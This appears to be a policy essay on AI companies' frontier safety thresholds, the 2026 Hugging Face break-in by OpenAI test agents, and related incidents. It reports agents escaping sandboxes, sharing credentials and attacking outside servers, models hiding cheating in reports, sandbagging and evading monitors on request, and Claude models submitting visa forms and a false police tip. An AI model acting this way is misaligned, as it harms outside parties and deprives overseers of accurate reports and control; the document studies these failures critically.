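| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Closer to the test's ceiling than the original version |

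OpenAI concluded that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High. Its written results don't state what score would count as High on any of the five tests, so a reader can see that the model improved but not how far it was from High.

The NanoGPT score is the share of the original training time that the model saves:

*score = (original time − new time) ÷ original time*

The best human solution scores 72%, which means it trains the small model about 3.6 times as fast as the original program. A model that beat this record would be a better programmer than anyone who had tried the task. But OpenAI points out that the task doesn't test whether a model could plan and run the training of a leading system, a job that uses many thousands of processors and in which mistakes cost millions of dollars.

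PostTrainBench Lite has a different limit. OpenAI compares the agent's work with a version of the same small model that its developer has already trained to follow instructions:

*score = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (developer's result − starting result)*

If the small model starts at 20%, the developer's version reaches 60% and the agent's version reaches 50%, the agent scores 0.75. The score is capped at 1, so an agent that matches the developer and one that does far better both score 1. That is adequate for judging whether a model is a useful assistant, but not for identifying the superhuman researcher in OpenAI's Critical level.

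OpenAI also replaced two older tests. Models were approaching the maximum score on one. The other turned out to contain problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions, so a low score on it could have made a capable model look weak.

Test scores can also overstate a model's ability because the model cheats or relies on memory. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. The model often played down or left out its cheating when it summarised the work for the user, although it called it cheating in its private reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on one hacking test and warns that the model's knowledge of old software flaws may have inflated it. In one task, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that.

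A model might instead underperform on purpose. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.6 Sol a reason to answer questions wrongly, and the model's accuracy didn't fall. But when testers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform without getting caught, it succeeded. This doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would underperform unprompted, but a low score from it is weaker evidence of inability than the same score from an older model.

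OpenAI did not rate GPT-6 Astra High for self-improvement when it released the model in September, but it gave that rating to the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the decision, which says that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first publicly released model at that level and that GPT-6.2 Sol fell short of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess the High level from those included for information, which makes it clearer which results counted.

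### Asking the staff

Someone still has to judge whether a set of test results shows that a model is equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career assistant. Anthropic's first condition requires even more judgement, because no company will stop all its researchers from working for a year to test whether a model can replace them. The obvious people to ask are the researchers who use the models every day.

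In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" (*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

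Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI said its agents did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. The assistant in the definition of High would do about one day's work a day, so by volume the agents had already passed that level. OpenAI had not given a High rating to GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time. Either OpenAI valued an agent's day much less than an engineer's, or it should already have rated the model High. The definition is too loose for an outsider to tell which.

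People can also be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but their tasks had taken 19% longer with the tools. Today's tools are far better, and researchers at an AI company may well be right that AI now saves them time. The trial is still a good reason not to base a rating on how much faster people say they are.

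Agents' own accounts of their work can also mislead the staff who rely on them. Mowshowitz notes that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their task reports. A researcher who reads 20 such reports a day could overestimate the agents through no fault of their own.

### Watching the pace

The third source of evidence is how fast a company's models are improving. This measure avoids arguments about what counts as an assistant, and it covers all of research, including the parts that no test includes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", was a November follow-up to the company's September article. It combined an index of model capability with counts of code and experiments and with researchers' views.

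The amount of research activity at an AI company is a poor guide to how fast its research advances. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because research has many bottlenecks. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 40 writing code, 20 choosing experiments and studying results, and 40 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the first two jobs ten times faster, the project takes 4 + 2 + 40 = 46 days, so the company finishes projects only about twice as fast even though it writes code ten times faster.

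The capability index has a different weakness. It takes time to reveal a change. In Anthropic's example, three months of normal progress multiply effective computing power by about 1.7, and three months of doubled progress multiply it by 3. A company whose estimates can be wrong by a factor of two couldn't reliably tell these apart. After six months the figures are 3 and 9, which are easier to distinguish, but by then a company progressing at the doubled rate has already made a year's normal progress.

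Google DeepMind's statements in autumn 2026 show that the pace of AI progress is hard to interpret even from inside a company. Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) reported that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation.

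A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to say the opposite. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International (November 2026) reported the remarks in "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases".

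Both statements could be accurate. Suppose people working alone used to add ten points a year to the index, but have made the easy discoveries and would now add only six. If AI adds the other four, it is a major factor in the gains, and the index still rises by ten points a year. Kavukcuoglu was speaking several weeks later, about AI's contribution rather than a change in speed. An executive promoting new models also has a reason to make AI's contribution sound large.

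Google DeepMind's acceleration level compares progress with historical rates, so the example's ten points a year would not trigger it. Anthropic requires progress to be both double the rate it would otherwise expect and double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly. If people alone would add only two of the ten points, AI would be responsible for 80% of the progress, but neither company's condition about pace would be met.

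Whether this gap matters depends on the danger. Governments and other institutions need time to adapt to new abilities, so the actual pace matters most to them. If the danger is that a model will sabotage its successor, the share of the work that models do matters more. Anthropic's sabotage threshold and Google DeepMind's level for stealth cover that risk separately, so the gap is less serious than it would be if pace were the only trigger.

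### What outside researchers found in 2026

Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested models on research itself, and at first sight they disagree.

Jaffe and Sherburn's "TasteVal" (October 2026) measured how well a model chooses experiments, a skill researchers often call taste. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend held throughout, the leading model in December 2025 needed roughly four times as much computing power as the best expert attempt.

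In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already seen the human method.

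In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from human researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering. The original researchers then judged the results and rejected both.

The studies can all be right because they cover different parts of the job. These include choosing the next experiment efficiently once someone has set the goal, thinking of a new method, building everything a study needs, and reaching a conclusion that an expert accepts. The studies also tested different models, and a few months between release dates can matter a great deal when one skill doubles every three months.

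For the thresholds, Epoch AI's result is the strongest evidence that those two models could not replace a whole research staff, because someone on the staff has to invent the methods. TasteVal is more worrying for the pace of research. In the 100-day project, faster coding did not shorten the 40 days of waiting. A model that needs 2.3 times less computing power to reach the same conclusion could cut the wait to about 17 days and the whole project to 23. The saving may be smaller in practice, because a company's own researchers have usually spent months on a problem and may choose experiments better than the recruited experts did.

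None of the three tests is large enough to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, since together they cover only eight tasks, one invention and two research questions. They are also hard to repeat, because once a discovery is published, later models learn about it in training. The newer models that Epoch AI tested had this advantage. The best source of fresh problems is unpublished work inside AI companies, which is where OpenAI got its 41 bugs, but outsiders can't inspect those problems as easily as a public benchmark.

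### The criticism of OpenAI's line

The most detailed criticism of these thresholds is a forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. It is mainly about the Critical level, at which OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The post argues that this level comes too late, that nobody can measure it and that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has reached it.

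The complaint about timing is convincing. If "several months" means six, the condition about pace applies only after six months of progress at five times the 2024 rate, equal to two and a half years at the 2024 rate. Using Anthropic's figure of 9-fold growth a year, effective computing power would have grown 243-fold (9²·⁵) by then, compared with threefold in a normal half-year. The other condition, a superhuman research scientist, could apply sooner, but a company that already has such a system has little time to prepare for it.

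The framework also leaves important terms undefined. It gives the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, but no method for deciding whether a later step is equally large. It doesn't specify how long "several months" is or provide a test for a superhuman researcher. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether the same year of releases met the condition.

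The post goes too far in suggesting that measurement error might hide a fivefold acceleration. It cites Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training methods become more efficient, which has a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ends of that range differ by a factor of about three, so this uncertainty could more easily hide a doubling, Anthropic's threshold, than a fivefold speed-up. The post's stronger point is that recent gains have come largely from later stages of training, where measurements are even less precise.

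The post's proposed replacement is a halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading conference. An independent body would run the test. This threshold is clear and would probably be reached before OpenAI's, but it depends on a measurement that METR can no longer make reliably. Two months is about 350 working hours, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored cheating. If the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, as the post assumes, the halt would come in about 17 months based on the lowest estimate and in just over a month based on the highest.

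The complaint about outside testers was accurate when the post appeared. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had used outside groups to test biology, cyberattack and sandbagging, but not self-improvement. It then brought in METR for GPT-5.6, which partly addressed the complaint. METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. But High requires far less than full automation, so that conclusion did not check OpenAI's decision that the model was below High.

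OpenAI has made decisions against its own convenience, which is evidence that a company can judge itself honestly. It declared GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattack in September and GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement in November. Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, gave it credit for admitting the November rating "rather than dodging". But OpenAI still released both models. A Critical rating for self-improvement would be much harder to give alone, because OpenAI would have to stop developing its best models while its competitors carried on.

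## Whether the triggers matched the harms that followed

We can judge whether an ability belonged on a company's list by checking when tests first found it, whether anyone was harmed through it, and how much warning the trigger gave. Tests alone can't settle this, because they show only whether a model has the ability. The comparison also has to include serious harms that no trigger covered, since a list can leave out something important.

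By December 2026, cyberattack was the listed capability with the clearest link to real damage. Models had broken into real organisations, once without anyone telling them to. No known incident had come close to the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The companies' thresholds did not cover the deaths that families had linked to companion chatbots in lawsuits, or the sexual pictures of real women and children that people had made with image generators.

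### Why quiet years prove little

Most triggers are meant for disasters that are unlikely in any one year. Suppose that models with a certain ability have a 2% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe. The chance of three years without one is 0.98³, or 94%. If the yearly risk is only 0.1%, that chance is 99.7%. Three such years are therefore weak evidence about which figure is right, even though one is 20 times the other. Any safeguards developers added during those years might also be the reason no catastrophe happened.

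Three years without a major incident don't prove that a company's safeguards work. Near misses are more informative, because a real danger usually causes many small failures for each large one. A model breaking into a company and doing limited damage would be better evidence about the cyberattack trigger than another year without a blackout.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers may adopt useless rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. They found robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity risks. The evidence for dangers that depend on future abilities came from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The report covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't include the incidents of 2026.

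### AI-run attacks before 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

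Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks at the time, so no trigger gave warning. Other models besides Claude were also involved in real attacks. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-linked groups were using general-purpose AI in their operations, but could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the technology.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

People chose the targets in the 2025 attacks, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models chose one themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to find out the most its models could do. The models worked on isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package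 server.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a file |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the server; an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and agents' messages at about this time |
| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity puts the server out of action; OpenAI rebuilds it, and agents soon get back online |
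| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
| 11 to 12 July | Agents use previously unknown software flaws to take over Hugging Face servers and collect internal passwords and keys |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose models were behind it |
| 19 to 21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents; it connects them to the attack and says so publicly |

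The agents were looking for ExploitGym's answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might be storing. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and some came from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer, but they had read the test's published code and believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

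Some agents refused to take part, and one tried to stop a transfer of private data. Another recognised that it had no permission to attack an outside company and paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" on their shared message board. OpenAI found that the agents had rarely given up on tasks that looked impossible. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

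The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) later updated its first announcement to add that the models had used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

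The kind of filters that a cyberattack threshold requires also held up Hugging Face's investigation. Its staff wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but the leading commercial models refused because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves. The attacking models, meanwhile, had been running with fewer restrictions than usual.

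### How much warning OpenAI had

OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattack gave about five months' warning of the break-in. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex became the company's first model at that level in February. The Critical rating came too late to give warning, because OpenAI gave it to a different model, Astra, on 1 September, about seven weeks after the break-in.

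Several experts told Nolan that the July models already seemed to meet the definition of Critical. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading covered the attack. But he pointed out that the definition mentions flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those used against Hugging Face were serious enough. The definition was too vague to settle whether the models were Critical, even after they had carried out a real attack.

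The agents' behaviour was a more specific warning than the rating. In late May, six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the server outage in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that, in a separate test, a second internal model from the same family as Astra used leftover key material to give itself administrator access.

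OpenAI already had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests because, according to Constantin, the company had underestimated the model. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The attack also exposed a weakness in policies that focus on release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. The company was testing the model's skill at cyberattack, the ability its threshold covers, and the test gave the model a reason and an opportunity to attack.

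### Visa applications and a false murder tip

In September, Anthropic published a follow-up on the tests in which its models had mistaken real systems for part of an exercise and attacked them. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to work with other agents or hide what it had done. Anthropic also reran one case with an altered transcript that gave stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, so mistaking real systems for an exercise can't fully explain the attacks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute separately saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the live internet.

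The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October needed much less skill. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a fee or an access token to reach data
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on a web tool

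Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. A State Department official said a model had submitted 20 visa applications, 19 of them in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none. A model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (Fortune, October 2026) identified the model as Claude Haiku 4.5.

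Anthropic judged that the incidents had done minimal real-world harm. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The Philadelphia police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

No sensible capability threshold would have prevented the false tip. Filling in a web form requires little capability, and Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, under its relatively light ASL-2 protections. The risk came from giving the model a live internet connection and a task that led it to a real website. Checking which outside systems each model can access would do more to prevent such incidents than further capability tests.

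The government responded with a trigger based on events. A White House task force told AI companies that reporting incidents involving their models and repairing the harm was "not optional", though Curi and colleagues note that it did not specify any penalty. This kind of trigger can't prevent the first incident, but it applies to models of any size and doesn't require anyone to predict which capability will cause harm.

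### Replication, self-improvement and weapons

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a model copying its own weights to outside computers and running there, except in a test. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a well-hidden copy would not appear in any report. The July incident is the obvious case to check, because the agents had administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster by 19 July, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face describes a model copying itself. Hugging Face found that the attackers' control system was "self-migrating", meaning it moved between public web services. That system sent the agents their instructions and did not contain the model.

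Writers who feared self-replication had worried about large numbers of AI systems acting together beyond human control. At OpenAI, the agents had little need to replicate because the company was already running many copies of the same model for its tests. Once the copies could leave each other messages, they divided up the work and shared passwords. A trigger designed to detect new copies would have missed this coordination.

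Nobody has traced a serious harm to AI self-improvement, and any such harm would be indirect and hard to trace. OpenAI gave its first High rating for this capability only in November 2026, so it is too early to say whether that threshold gives enough warning.

The weapons thresholds led to safeguards before any known disaster. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added protections to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. No biological or chemical attack carried out with a model's help is publicly known. The safeguards may be part of the reason, but materials and laboratory skills are hard to get, which may matter more, and few people may have tried.

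Smaller attacks fall below the companies' weapons thresholds, which cover far deadlier weapons. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. The explosion injured seven people. He could have found much of the same information with a search engine.

### Companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families later sued too. Character.AI and Google, which had close business ties to it, agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

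The cases were settled, so no court decided whether Character.AI's chatbots had caused the deaths. It is hard to isolate one cause of a suicide, and some people turn to chatbots because they are already lonely or depressed. Bengio and colleagues found that companion apps had tens of millions of users and that a small share of them showed signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. That share could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

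A capability threshold would have protected these users poorly. The models behind companion apps were not the most capable of their time, and the ability to hold an affectionate conversation is harmless for most people. The danger depended much more on who was using the service, for how long, and how the chatbot responded when a user talked about suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots regardless of their general ability and requires the companies that run them to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

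### Sexualised deepfakes

Bengio and colleagues consider the harm from sexualised deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people) well documented, though they found little systematic data on how common or severe it is. In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

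xAI had a frontier safety policy at the time, but a model could meet all its conditions on weapons, cyberattack and loss of control and still undress a stranger in a photograph.

The European Union responded by banning nudification apps from 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying" (December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It came from the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The ban applies to a particular use of AI, so ordinary photo editing remains legal even though it uses much the same ability.

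### Persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of trigger capabilities in April 2025. "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results are strong evidence of the ability, but raising money for a charity is not a catastrophic harm.

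A chatbot could also change people's views without their noticing, which would be more worrying. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested this in "Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views". They gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

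These results give OpenAI's decision some support, because the hidden version of the danger was weak. A one-point effect could still matter in a close election if it carried over to votes, and the experiment covered only one kind of issue. Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI for manipulation was documented but not widespread. On this evidence, Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation in high-stakes settings is a reasonable precaution, but so far there is no large documented harm to support it.

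### The triggers compared

| Trigger | When tests showed the ability | Known harm through it | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | December 2024, on machines the testers had prepared; 2026, across weakly defended networks | No documented case outside tests | Nearly two years since the first result, though the leading companies no longer use it as a trigger by itself |
| Self-improvement | OpenAI's first High rating came in November 2026 | None traced to it | Too early to judge |
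| Autonomy | Rising steadily; by May 2026 the best models were near the limit of METR's tests | Helped agents keep up the attack on Hugging Face for days | Little from OpenAI's list, which had stopped tracking it as a separate risk in 2025 |
| Weapons help | From 2025, several developers could not rule it out | No known biological or chemical attack | Safeguards came before any known disaster |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI's first High rating came in February 2026 | Spying in 2025; the Hugging Face break-in in 2026 | No threshold at Anthropic in 2025; about five months at OpenAI in 2026 |
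| Persuasion | By June 2026, AI beat expert humans | Some manipulation, not yet widespread | OpenAI had dropped the trigger; Google DeepMind had added it |

Autonomy is the hardest trigger to assess because it rarely causes harm on its own. To break into Hugging Face, the agents needed hacking skills, but they also needed to keep going for days after a less persistent system would have stopped. OpenAI's list classifies such an attack as a cyberattack, which makes it easier to overlook persistence as something to test and train for. After the incident, OpenAI began changing its training to reward models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible.

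### Ordinary harm and rare catastrophe

A critic can argue that the writers of these lists were so worried about future disasters that they overlooked harm already happening. Teenagers had died, and women and children had found fake sexual pictures of themselves online, while companies wrote thresholds for abilities their models did not yet have. OpenAI's criteria made this oversight almost inevitable, because a harm that kills one person at a time can't meet a standard of thousands of deaths from a single cause unless somebody adds up the cases.

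The companies can reply that the lists were never meant to cover everything. A bereaved family can sue, and a parliament can ban an app once it sees what the app does. These remedies would do little after an engineered epidemic, because no company could compensate the victims and a ban wouldn't undo the deaths. If other laws deal with ordinary harm, a frontier safety policy can reasonably concentrate on the catastrophes those laws can't handle.

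This explains well why the lists look as they do, but it assumes that the other laws work, and here they worked slowly. The EU's ban took effect about 11 months after the flood of images from Grok. Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 ("Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy", Futurism, October 2026). In early December a bidder offered just over $32 million for its platform. A family that wins a lawsuit against a company in that position may still recover very little.

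The bankruptcy shows that lawsuits are an unreliable remedy for ordinary harm and would be hopeless after a catastrophe. Companies therefore have good reason to keep thresholds for rare disasters, but they also need separate rules for products that talk to children or edit photographs of real people. Those rules can depend on how a product is used and can apply before the model becomes more capable.

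The lists also had gaps in the area they were written for. They mostly covered a criminal misusing a released model, or a model escaping by copying itself. The most serious incident of 2026 began with a company testing its own models. The agents attacked an outside business to get answers that would not have raised their scores. The incident involved no criminal, no released product doing its normal work and no copied weights.

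## Whether reaching a threshold brought the promised obligations

Even a well-chosen and well-tested trigger achieves nothing unless the company then does what it promised. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI treated four thresholds for weapons and cyberattack as reached, and they added safeguards each time. The promises they kept were mostly the less demanding ones. OpenAI's promise to halt development led to a partial slowdown lasting weeks, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before having to keep it.

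### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it had not established that the model could give such help. It applied the protections as a precaution because, unlike with every earlier model, it could not rule the ability out.

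Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller models that check conversations for help with weapons. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's weights, which would slow a thief and give staff more time to notice. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. The earlier requirement may have been unreasonable, but anyone who had relied on it got less than Anthropic had promised.

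According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company described in June 2025 the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's framework required strong security and protection against misuse before release, and the company launched ChatGPT agent with both.

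Precaution makes sense here because the question is so hard to settle and a filter on weapons questions affects few customers. But because the filter affects so few customers, these two cases are weak evidence of what a company will do when the obligation is expensive.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Coulton (2025) reported in a short Bloomberg item, *OpenAI*, that OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to get that rating for cyberattack. The rating obliged the company to provide strong security, protection against misuse, and protection against the model acting against the company's wishes when staff used it on a large scale.

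The Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping the protection against the model itself. OpenAI replied that it needed this protection only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

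The OpenAI framework lists risks in one column of a table and the required safeguards in the next. The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", appears only in the risk column. The safeguards column contains no such condition, so the Midas Project's reading fits the text better.

OpenAI's reading has some basis, since a safeguard is supposed to address the risk listed beside it. The framework also accepts a lack of autonomy as one possible argument that a model is safe. But OpenAI needed evidence for that argument, and it had only proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

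The disputed passage concerned the risk that a model might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring. Five months later, other OpenAI models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face.

### Astra reaches Critical

If a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattack, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes a High standard but leaves the Critical one for later.

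On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It told the public the next day. By then it was already tightening security on its research systems because of the break-in, and that work overlapped with its response to the test results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
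| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week stop, and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities open only to a small group of testers |

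Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. In August, OpenAI cited both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. In September, it linked the two-week stop to the break-in. OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack, according to Fortune (2026).

Because Astra might be rated Critical, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of it, monitored all its tool use, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent. If the monitoring raised a top-priority alert, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

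OpenAI had some good evidence for releasing Astra. In tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the break-in, with very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

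OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. A good result from Astra therefore deserves less trust than the same result from Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

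### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI did not halt development in the ordinary sense. It continued smaller-scale training and testing through August and restarted its largest run four days before it confirmed the rating.

OpenAI can argue from the framework's wording that the obligation to halt never took effect. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI did not declare this until 1 September. If the company only forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development but not a halt. The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, which a company could do by approving a document. By 1 September OpenAI had described controls that it considered sufficient.

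This defence fits the text but greatly weakens the promise. A model can be dangerous before its developer finishes assessing it, and Astra may well have had the same abilities in mid-August. Outsiders also can't check whether the controls met a Critical standard, because the framework doesn't contain one.

OpenAI did delay a leading product and devote computing power to its new monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. Arguably, OpenAI partly served the purpose of its promise without doing what most readers would have expected from the word "halt".

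The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the slowdown as the company keeping its word, and that Boaz Barak, one of its safety researchers, was proud that it was "erring on the side of caution". The article also raises the possibility that the caution came too late, since OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks.

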